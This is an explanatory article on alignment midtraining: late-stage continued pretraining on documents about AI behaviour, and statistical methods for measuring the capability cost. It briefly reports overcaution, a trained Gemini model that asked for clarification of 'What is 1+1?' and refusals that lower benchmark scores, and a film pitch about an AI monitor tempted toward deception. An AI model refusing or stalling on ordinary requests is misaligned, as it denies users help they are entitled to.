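# Late-stage continued pretraining to change a language model's behaviour: the evidence on capability cost

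## What a late-stage continued pretraining phase is

A late-stage continued pretraining phase, or late-stage phase for short, is extra training that developers give a language model near the end of pretraining or after it, on documents chosen to change the model's values or behaviour. The documents resemble ordinary web text, such as news articles, short stories, research reports and forum threads. Another language model usually writes them, and they are usually about how an AI system behaves or should behave. The phase typically uses hundreds of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions.

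In 2026 researchers at Geodesic Research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published experiments with phases of this kind. The phase is appealing partly because it may add the wanted behaviour while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

### From random numbers to an assistant

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers usually written together as $\theta$, determine those probabilities. They start out random. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to reduce its prediction error. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that error is the next-token loss:

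$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one chance in a hundred adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth or good conduct. Training works out in which direction each parameter would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

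$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. (The optimisers in actual use refine this rule, but the learning rate plays the same part in them.) Developers raise it from near zero over a warm-up period and then let it decay, often along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(s) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi s}{S}\right)$$

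Here $s$ is the current step and $S$ is the length of the decay. Large early updates change the model quickly, and small late ones let it settle. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects the schedules of several real models. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate rose to 0.0006, fell along the cosine curve to 0.00006 over 6.5 trillion tokens, and then fell linearly to zero. Other developers hold the rate constant for most of the run and drop it quickly at the end, commonly saving their best data for the drop. Updates are tiny by the end of either schedule, so anyone who wants to change the model afterwards has to raise the rate again or accept that each document will change it very little.

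Midtraining grew out of this final stretch. It keeps the next-token loss but uses a smaller, more carefully selected mix of data. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a series of "annealing-style phases" (annealing means decaying the learning rate) that improve the data, adapt the schedule and lengthen the text a model can handle. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. The midtraining data consisted of long documents, higher-quality text and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Midtraining also extended the models' context window from 2,048 tokens to 16,384.

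Pretraining produces a base model, which may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages continue that way. Post-training turns it into an assistant in up to three steps. The first, supervised finetuning, trains the model on conversations that contain the desired replies. It still uses the next-token loss, but developers usually compute the loss only on the reply's tokens. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for this step, about 4 billion tokens over two passes. Preference training then uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other, and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse. Tice and colleagues used 270,000 pairs. They did not use the third step, reinforcement learning, which commercial developers generally add. In this step, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training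 makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

Each stage starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) expresses this as a nest of operations,

$$M_{\text{post}}[M_{\text{mid}}[M_{\text{pre}}[M_{\text{rand}}]]]$$

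with the random starting parameters in the middle, and treats the performance of the final model as the thing to maximise. Its title gives an example of why that matters: learning-rate decay is standard in pretraining, and yet leaving it out is supposed to help the later finetuning. A late-stage phase is one more operation in the nest, and the same warning applies to it. Its effects on the base model and its effects on the eventual assistant can differ.

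### Where the phase can go

Developers can mix the documents into midtraining or train on them in a separate phase afterwards. Tice and colleagues tried both. In some models, documents about well-behaved AI systems made up about 500 million of the 50 billion midtraining tokens, or roughly 1%. In others, they used the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, together with 500 million tokens of replay (data repeated from the earlier stage so that the model keeps what it learned), so the new documents made up half the tokens. This was the first controlled study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, and it compared both approaches with adding the documents throughout pretraining.

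OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a still more concentrated version. The researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained it on 230,000 of the documents from Tice and colleagues, around 340 million tokens, with no other data mixed in. They then used supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering.

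The remaining option is to apply the phase to a model that is already an assistant. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* started with a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had already been through supervised finetuning. Such a model has conversational and tool-using skills that a base model lacks, so there is more for the phase to damage.

### What the names mean

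Authors use the names for these procedures loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) says that midtraining "lacks a standard definition" and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses specialised data still mixed with general data. The phase is normally smaller than pretraining and larger than post-training. OpenAI's run only partly fits this definition because it came between the two phases but mixed in no general data.

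Continued pretraining, in its plain sense, is further next-token training of an existing model on a new set of documents. Tu and colleagues define it more narrowly, by contrast with midtraining. They say midtraining deliberately keeps a share of pretraining data and continues the learning-rate schedule, while continued pretraining does neither and may therefore weaken the model's general abilities. This definition partly assumes the loss of general abilities that needs to be tested. It also conflicts with usage, since Tice and colleagues call their separate run continued pretraining although half of it is replay. The plain sense is safer because it leaves any such loss to be measured.

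"Synthetic document finetuning" means next-token training on documents that a language model has written to implant a belief or a trait. The term does not specify when in a model's training this happens. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied it as a way to change a model's factual beliefs and found that it often succeeds, though not always. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, classes it as a knowledge-editing technique in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, use the name for training a base model at Anthropic, which others would call midtraining. Google DeepMind uses "midtraining" even for a model that has already had chat training. OpenAI's "alignment midtraining" is the narrowest of these terms. It means a late-stage phase of training on documents about how an AI system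 should or does behave.

So the starting checkpoint, the share of general data, the learning rate and the training that followed are much better guides to what happened in an experiment than its name.

### From a short specification to thousands of documents

The training documents are usually generated from a short text that sets out the intended behaviour. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think, behave and weigh competing goals. Kutasov and colleagues publish their procedure and many of the prompts. Claude first lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts or podcast transcripts, then splits them into several thousand subtypes, such as a French podcast known for scepticism about AI progress. It drafts several documents for each subtype within one context window, because a model repeats itself less when it can see its earlier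 drafts. A fresh instance of Claude criticises each draft against the constitution and rewrites it. The documents are then scored for consistency with the constitution, and the researchers drop the low-scoring ones. The researchers instruct Claude not to invent facts about the world and to write in a range of tones, including some documents critical of the constitution. The full collection came to more than 300 million tokens.

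Researchers at Google DeepMind started with a list of desired traits and split it into single traits. They found it useful to decide in advance, for each document, which trait it should embody, what the AI would do to show that trait, and why that action counts as showing it. The documents were then critiqued, rewritten and filtered, and near-duplicates were removed.

Most of this work goes into avoiding accidental patterns. Each document can be fine on its own, yet training on the whole collection can still produce absurd behaviour. Google DeepMind's early documents, for instance, kept repeating a story in which a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. In the chat data, the examples of Gemini asking for clarification were sensible, but the model trained on them asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". If nearly every example contains a situation that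 calls for the trait, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to display the trait always.

Documents and chat examples can illustrate the same trait, such as keeping AI systems under human control, in quite different ways. One document in the set that OpenAI used is a film pitch called "The Watcher Within", in which an AI monitor in a data centre reviews code from a companion AI, has to choose between deception and truth, and chooses transparency, which preserves human control. In a chat example from Kutasov and colleagues, a security architect for a power grid explains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10 per cent of network capacity, and asks how far to raise that threshold for automated responses. The assistant declines to name a figure, because operations staff, executives and perhaps regulators ought to decide, and then helps with the analysis.

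The chat example demonstrates the assistant's behaviour in the format users will see. The film pitch contains no user or reply. It describes an AI from the outside and can narrate its motives, but it will change the assistant only if the model applies what it has learned about AI systems in general to its own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues nevertheless found advantages to training on documents. They converted sets of documents about the constitution into questions and answers with the same content and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination, but only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suspect that a model has already learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar facts may also teach it that the assistant makes things up, but they say they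 don't fully understand the effect.

### Why developers want such a phase

The most obvious reason to use a late-stage phase is that pretraining takes so much compute. Tice and colleagues' base models each took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train, and those models are small. Recent production systems are trained on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, compared with 70 or 80 in that study. Developers don't want to repeat a run of that size to test a revised set of documents. They can instead start a late-stage phase from an existing checkpoint, and return to that checkpoint if the phase goes wrong. OpenAI chose midtraining for much the same reason, because it judged midtraining easier to derisk than a change to pretraining and so more likely to be adopted.

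The other reason is that a set of chat demonstrations is compatible with many rules, and the model may learn one that its developers did not intend. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, built a toy case from chats that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, on documents that explained the preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained them as a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. This is good evidence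 that documents can determine which value a model learns from ambiguous chats, but weaker evidence about complicated principles, since both values here are simple.

Kutasov and colleagues also hypothesise that in situations the chats do not cover at all, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AI systems act, and that much of this comes from science fiction. If so, documents about well-behaved AI would improve what the model falls back on.

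### The claim and its four premises

The claim that a late-stage phase adds behaviour and leaves ability intact depends on four premises.

1. **The phase changes behaviour.** The change has to show up in situations unlike those in the documents, and against a fair comparison. The best is a matched control, a model given the same amount of extra training on neutral data, because any extra training may shift behaviour somewhat.
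2. **The change persists.** Unless the phase comes last, finetuning and reinforcement learning follow it, often on far more data, and none of that data need have anything to do with the added trait.
3. **Measured abilities are preserved.** The model should score about as well as an otherwise identical model that skipped the phase. The difference between the two is the capability cost.
4. **The measurements would have caught a loss.** An unchanged average is reassuring only if the tests cover the abilities at risk and are precise enough to register a drop.

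The last premise needs checking, because a benchmark of science questions cannot show that a model has become worse at calling tools, and a test of the base model may not predict how the finished assistant will perform. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a recipe for midtraining models that carry out long tasks with tools. Midtraining improved several base-model scores, including measures of cross-file code modelling, but those scores did not track the results after post-training closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe. The developers therefore gave each midtrained model and its starting checkpoint the same supervised finetuning, on up to 100 billion tokens, and compared the results.

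## How capability loss is defined and measured

Capability cost is the difference between two models' scores, so it depends on which model the developers choose for comparison. In an invented example, a base model answers 60% of the questions on a mathematics test correctly. Its developers train it on a billion tokens of behaviour documents in a late-stage phase, then give it ordinary post-training, and the finished assistant scores 66%. They also put two other copies of the base model through the same post-training. One skips the late-stage phase and scores 67%. The other, a matched control, first trains on a billion tokens of ordinary midtraining data instead of the behaviour documents and scores 69%.

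| Comparison model | Its score | Score with the phase | Apparent effect of the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model before the phase | 60% | 66% | gain of 6 points |
| A model that skipped the phase | 67% | 66% | loss of 1 point |
| A matched control | 69% | 66% | loss of 3 points |

The base model is a poor comparison here, because the difference from it includes everything the model learned in post-training. It works only for a test taken straight after the phase. The model that skipped the phase is the right comparison for a developer who wants to add the phase to an otherwise unchanged pipeline. The matched control suits a developer with a fixed training budget, who could have used the billion tokens for something else.

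The three-point gap to the matched control combines two kinds of loss:

$$\underbrace{S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{phase}}}_{3} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{skipped}} - S_{\text{phase}})}_{1\ \text{(damage)}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{skipped}})}_{2\ \text{(displacement)}}$$

Damage, or forgetting, is the loss of an ability that the model would otherwise have had. Displacement occurs when the behaviour documents take the place of data that would have taught the model more. Additional ordinary training makes up for displacement, whereas damage is a reason to change the continued-pretraining phase itself. The distinction is a little rough, since the documents may teach some useful things while erasing others, and the one-point difference is the net effect.

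Published studies use different baselines. Tice and colleagues compared the models that had a separate late-stage run with one that skipped the extra billion tokens, so their seven-benchmark table cannot show displacement for those models. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared each of almost 30 trained models with the checkpoint it started from.

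### What the tests measure and what they can miss

The simplest measure is next-token loss on general text that the model has not seen. It needs no questions, answer key or judge, and every token contributes to it, so it can detect very small changes. Because its units are hard to interpret, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, convert it into a compute multiplier, which shows roughly how much training has been lost. If a finetuned model predicts pretraining text only as well as a model pretrained on 10% fewer tokens, the multiplier is 90%.

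Held-out loss averages over all kinds of text, so a model could forget most of what it knew about an obscure programming library and the average would barely change. It is also less informative for a finished assistant, because post-training has deliberately moved the model away from predicting web pages. For an instruction-tuned model, Marek and colleagues switched to average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

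Multiple-choice tests are cheap, and they work on base models if the model knows the format. (This is why Tice and colleagues put multiple-choice questions in their midtraining data.) Guessing complicates the scores. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. With accuracy $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is then

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

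If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, 52% accuracy on four-option questions means it knows 36% of the answers and guesses another 16% correctly. At 25% accuracy it would know none of them, so an unchanged score would not be evidence about forgetting. This correction for guessing is only approximate, because real models often have partial knowledge and can rule out an option or two. Choosing an option is also easier than producing an answer.

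Other tests, commonly GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, require the model to write its answer. A program searches the model's text for the final number, and the search rule can affect the score more than anything the developers did to the model. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, rescored the same GSM8K outputs from a single model with a different rule, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. That was one model on one task, but the increase is much larger than most claimed capability costs. Late-stage training on essays and film pitches could easily change how a model sets out its answers, and a scoring program might then record the change as worse mathematics. Harmon and colleagues saw something similar in a model specialised for code, which might answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, sometimes with the answer embedded in it.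 Including a few worked examples in the prompt helped, which suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge.

Benchmarks normally mark refusals as wrong answers, so a phase that makes a model more cautious can also make it appear less knowledgeable. The Google DeepMind model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" would have failed that question on an arithmetic test, even though it could presumably do the sum. An assistant that won't answer is less useful to users, but this is a behavioural problem and probably needs a different remedy from lost capability. Researchers should therefore count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

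Coding tests run the program the model wrote. Tool-use tests check whether the model completed a task, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase. Both are closer to what people use assistants for than isolated questions are, and because a single bad step can ruin a long task, they can expose damage that isolated questions do not. But it's often unclear why a model failed. It may have forgotten how to program, or it may have put a bracket in the wrong place when calling a tool. Small models may also lack the skills to do the tasks at all, which is why Tice and colleagues did not test theirs on tasks with tools and long contexts.

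In a side-by-side comparison, a person or another language model reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. This measures clarity and helpfulness, which have no answer key. But it is a weak test of ability after late-stage training, because judges also respond to the behaviour that the training added. They may prefer a franker or friendlier reply and overlook a mistake in it.

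Post-training makes all these measures harder to interpret. Some losses in a base model disappear once it becomes an assistant. Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved mathematics results considerably, and they think this is largely because the assistant can use existing knowledge without a carefully written prompt. A phase that only made a base model harder to prompt might therefore leave the assistant's capabilities intact. Post-training can also hide losses that remain. If it includes many thousands of arithmetic problems, a model that went through the phase and its control may get the same arithmetic score, even though the phase erased facts that post-training never covered. Developers therefore need to test before and after post-training, on subjects that it covers and subjects that it does not.

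Test settings can also hide a change. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Even when three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model behaved like one trained only on correct advice if reasoning was on, but with reasoning off its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured behaviour, not ability, but it seems plausible that a long chain of reasoning could also make up for weaker recall.

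### Sampling error

The questions on a test are a sample of those it could have contained, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For a model that gets 35% of them right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 / 1319}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. The difference between two such models' scores includes both errors, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±1.96 standard errors, or about ±3.6 points.

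Smaller tests are much worse at detecting losses. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that OpenAI used to check its midtrained models, has 198 questions. At 75% correct, the standard error is about 3.1 points, and the interval on a difference between two models is about ±8.5 points. On this calculation, a model could lose five points of scientific ability without the test clearly showing it.

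The formula can also understate the standard error, because questions often come in related groups. MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions but only 250 problems, each in several languages, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic models, the standard error nearly doubled on MGSM and tripled on DROP, which has many questions about each passage.

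Some of the error in a score arises because a model may get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces this part. In an example of Miller's with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, averaging four attempts halves the variance of the score. Each further attempt reduces the variance by less, and even an unlimited number would remove only two thirds of the original variance, because the rest depends on which questions are in the test.

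### Counting the questions that changed

The intervals above are calculated as if the two models had answered different questions. Both models normally answer the same questions, and similar models tend to get the same ones right and wrong, so researchers can estimate the difference more precisely by comparing the models question by question.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. After the phase, the model gets 60 questions wrong that it used to get right, and 50 right that it used to get wrong. The net loss is 10 questions, or 1 percentage point. Writing $b$ for the newly wrong and $c$ for the newly right, the standard error of that difference is

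$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{110 - 0.1}}{1000} \approx 0.0105$$

or about 1.05 points. If the scores were near 50% and the researchers ignored the pairing, they would get 2.2. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 3.1 points to a gain of about 1.1.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counts for a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar devised in 1947. If average ability has not changed, each of the 110 changed questions is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 110 tosses about one time in five, so these results are not good evidence of a decline. The 890 questions on which the models agree don't affect the test. With enough questions, Kübler and colleagues could attribute a drop of only 0.3 points to a real decline.

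Although the net change is small, the model now fails 6% of the questions on the test that it used to answer correctly. Harmon and colleagues argue that factual knowledge should be judged by this figure, because remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. Gains on other questions offset many such losses in net scores. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them, which use less memory. The typical share of questions whose result changed was about five times the typical net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

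Not all 60 newly wrong answers should be counted as forgotten, because unchanged models also flip answers between runs, as Kübler and colleagues point out. Even with sampling randomness turned off, tiny rounding differences between computers can change a model's answer. If the original model is run twice and gets 45 questions wrong the second time that it got right the first, then most of the 60 are probably noise. Kaplan calls this comparison of a model with itself a null test, and it requires only one more run of the benchmark.

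Guessing produces flips as well. If $a_{\text{pre}}$ and $a_{\text{post}}$ are the accuracies before and after training, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that become wrong by luck alone as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1}$$

and subtract it from the observed share. If the 1,000 questions had four options each and the model's accuracy fell from 55% to 54%, the formula would give 6.9%. That is more than the 6% observed, so the estimate of forgetting would be zero. But the formula assumes that the two guesses are independent. A model and its slightly retrained successor are likely to guess alike, in which case the correction removes some real forgetting. The truth in this example is probably somewhere between 0% and 6%, and repeated runs are the best way to narrow it down.

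Repeated runs also reveal partial losses. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports 1,275 later checks, during a reinforcement learning experiment, on problems that a model had once solved at every attempt. In 269 of these checks, about 21%, the model solved the problem on some attempts and failed on others. Some of these cases reflect chance rather than forgetting, since a model with a true success rate of 95% on a problem will sometimes solve it at every attempt. A test with one attempt per question would not have shown these mixed results, because it would have marked each problem either right or wrong.

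Together, pairing and repetition let small tests detect much smaller differences between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models that score near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduces that to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4.

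### Variation between training runs

All these calculations treat the two models as fixed. A claim about a late-stage phase is more general, because it also covers what would happen if someone repeated the phase. A new run with the documents in a different order produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score, and adding test questions does not reduce that variation.

Suppose that scores vary between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of one point. With one run for the phase and one for the control, this variation gives the difference in scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.4 points. Combining this with the standard error of 1.05 points from the paired example gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, which widens the 95% interval from ±2.1 points to about ±3.5. With five runs of each, the interval would be about ±2.4 points.

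The size of the variation is usually unknown. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their pretraining runs, and they note that reshuffled data may account for some of the benchmark differences in their models. Work on compression suggests that small random choices can affect results. Singh compared two compression methods that each require a small text sample for setup, and drew that sample five times. In 5 of 8 comparisons, which method performed better depended on the sample.

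The compute required is a weaker reason not to repeat a late-stage phase than not to repeat pretraining. Five repetitions of the separate late-stage run in Tice and colleagues' study, with supervised finetuning after each, would take less than a twentieth of the tokens used to train the base model.

### Showing that a loss is small

Researchers often report that a training phase made "no significant difference" to a benchmark and conclude that it did no harm. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, describe this as one of the most widespread misreadings of statistics in science. A result can be non-significant because any loss is negligible or because the test was too small to detect it, so poor tests produce non-significant results more often.

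An equivalence test avoids this. Before looking at the results, the researchers state a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out a loss larger than the margin, and separately whether they rule out a gain larger than the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within that margin. In practice this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. For the 1,000-question example, the 90% interval is $-1 \pm 1.645 \times 1.05$, or from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 0.7. The models are equivalent within ±3 points, but the data do not establish equivalence within ±2. (A developer who only cares about losses can ignore the upper end.)

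The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree. With a disagreement rate $p_d$ and a margin $m$, Singh gives

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence when the true difference is zero. In the example the models disagree on 11% of questions, so a two-point margin needs about 1,700 questions and a one-point margin needs about 6,800. For GPQA, Singh calculates that a typical compressed model needs 749 questions at a two-point margin, nearly four times as many as GPQA Diamond contains. If a late-stage phase changes more answers than compression does, the requirement goes up.

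There is no formula for choosing the equivalence margin, and a wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ±10 points to test whether models did equally well in both languages. Four models showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points and still counted as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for comparing two languages, but few developers would say that a late-stage training phase that lowered scores by 4.8 points had caused no capability loss. Tomek and colleagues do not consider the need for judgement a flaw, provided that researchers state the margin prominently and justify it.

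The result also depends on whether the margin applies to each benchmark or to an average. If a model drops seven points on one of seven benchmarks and stays level on the rest, the average falls by one point, and an equivalence test on the average with a two-point margin could pass. To claim that abilities are intact, developers would have to set a margin for each ability they care about.

### The alignment tax and earlier capability checks

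Researchers were checking for capability costs before anyone used the term "midtraining". In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) finetuned versions of GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers that reflected a chosen set of values. One answer, for example, explained that standards of beauty differ between people and cultures. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior*. Human raters judged the finetuned models closer to the intended values than the originals, and the largest models changed the most.

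Solaiman and Dennison had a good control for their behaviour results, a set of models finetuned on 100 neutral passages from books and Wikipedia. These models' toxicity fell between that of the original models and the values-trained ones, so some of the improvement came from training on well-written text of any kind. To test capabilities, they compared the largest values-trained model (175 billion parameters) to the original GPT-3, and most scores were within 1% of each other. This is encouraging, but finetuning on 80 short texts was unlikely to do much damage, and a late-stage phase uses thousands of times as much data.

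In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used the term "alignment tax" for the performance a model loses when its behaviour is improved. For their basic test, they put a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations with a helpful assistant in front of each task instead of retraining the models. Small models became worse at tasks such as writing Python functions, perhaps because the prompt confused them. Large models did about as well as before, so their alignment tax was close to zero. However, a prompt does not change a model's parameters, so it cannot cause forgetting.

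OpenAI found a clearer loss of capability in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but reinforcement learning had made it worse on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the training greatly reduced these losses.

Statistical practice has improved since then, but unevenly. Miller recommended standard errors and paired comparisons in 2024, and Kübler and colleagues have released a paired test that works with a widely used benchmarking program. Yet *evalci* (2026), which presents another such tool, says researchers still largely report scores without error bars. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance. Some of these omissions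 also appear in research on late-stage training phases. Tice and colleagues, for instance, put error bars on their misalignment rates but not on their benchmark scores.

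## Why a further training phase can erase abilities

A language model uses the same parameters for many skills, such as continuing a film pitch, adding fractions and naming capital cities. A training step that improves its predictions on new documents therefore also changes its predictions on everything else. Often the change is harmless or even useful, but it can also cause forgetting.

### What one update does to an old ability

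Write $L_{\text{old}}$ for the model's loss on text like its pretraining data and $L_{\text{new}}$ for its loss on the new documents, with gradients $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$. A step on the new documents moves the parameters by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. If the step is small, the old loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,(g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}}$$

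The dot product in the first term multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and sums the results. If the sum is positive, the same step lowers both losses, but if it is negative, the gradients point in opposing directions and the step raises the old loss, which researchers call gradient interference. The second term depends on the curvature of the old loss, $H_{\text{old}}$, which describes how steeply that loss climbs as the parameters move.

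Take an invented model with only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and these losses:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-1)^2 + 10(b-1)^2\right], \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a-3)^2 + (b-2)^2\right]$$

Pretraining has brought the model to $a = b = 1$, where the old loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, two steps on the new documents give:

| | $(a, b)$ | Old loss | New loss | $g_{\text{old}}$ | $g_{\text{new}}$ | Dot product |
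|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 0 | 2.50 | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | 0 |
| After one step | (1.2, 1.1) | 0.07 | 2.03 | (0.2, 1.0) | (−1.8, −0.9) | −1.26 |
| After two steps | (1.38, 1.19) | 0.25 | 1.64 | (0.38, 1.9) | (−1.62, −0.81) | −2.15 |

The first step raises the old loss even though the old gradient is zero, and the increase comes entirely from curvature. Most of it comes from $b$, even though $b$ moves half as far as $a$, because the old loss is ten times as sensitive to $b$. By the second step the gradients oppose each other, so interference adds $0.1 \times 1.26 = 0.126$ to the old loss, and curvature adds another 0.057.

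A model at the end of pretraining is in roughly the starting position. Its loss on old text has nearly stopped falling, so the average gradient on that text is small, and the early damage depends mainly on how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters. (The gradient for a single skill can still be large, since the gradients for different skills partly cancel in the average.)

### What determines the size of the loss

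Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove an upper limit on the damage from a single step. If $L_{\text{batch}}$ is the model's loss on the examples used in that step, then

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\, \eta \sqrt{L_{\text{batch}}} + C_2\, \eta^2 L_{\text{batch}}$$

The square root appears because the gradient depends on the gap between the model's predictions and the actual text, and the loss limits how large that gap can be. Text unlike anything in pretraining has a high loss, so it allows large and potentially damaging updates. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ are unknown, so the formula gives an upper bound but cannot predict how much a model will forget.

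Han, Song and Park (2026) show in *A Deafening Silence* how much the learning rate and the amount of training matter. They trained Pythia 410M, a small open model, on computer code with no old data mixed in, and measured its loss on other kinds of text. The last column converts the rise in loss into the typical fall in the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

| Learning rate | Tokens of code | Rise in loss on other text | Fall in probability |
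|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 40 million | 0.08 | 8% |
| 0.0001 | 40 million | 0.32 | 28% |
| 0.0001 | 400 million | 1.27 | 72% |

The longest run, on code, was about as long as a late-stage phase and did severe damage. Essays about AI may do less, because they are closer to general text than code is, and this distance mattered a good deal in the same experiments. The loss on other text rose by 0.04 after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. Han and colleagues estimate that the Korean run's higher learning rate accounts for roughly a factor of four, but even allowing for that, the loss rose much more after Korean than after code.

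A small dataset can also damage a model's abilities if it is narrow. Prashant and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter assistant, on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 19.6 points, and its score on a test of following instructions fell by 9.4 points. Thousands of similar examples probably keep moving the parameters in the same direction, whereas updates from varied text partly cancel out.

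### The drop at the start of a new phase

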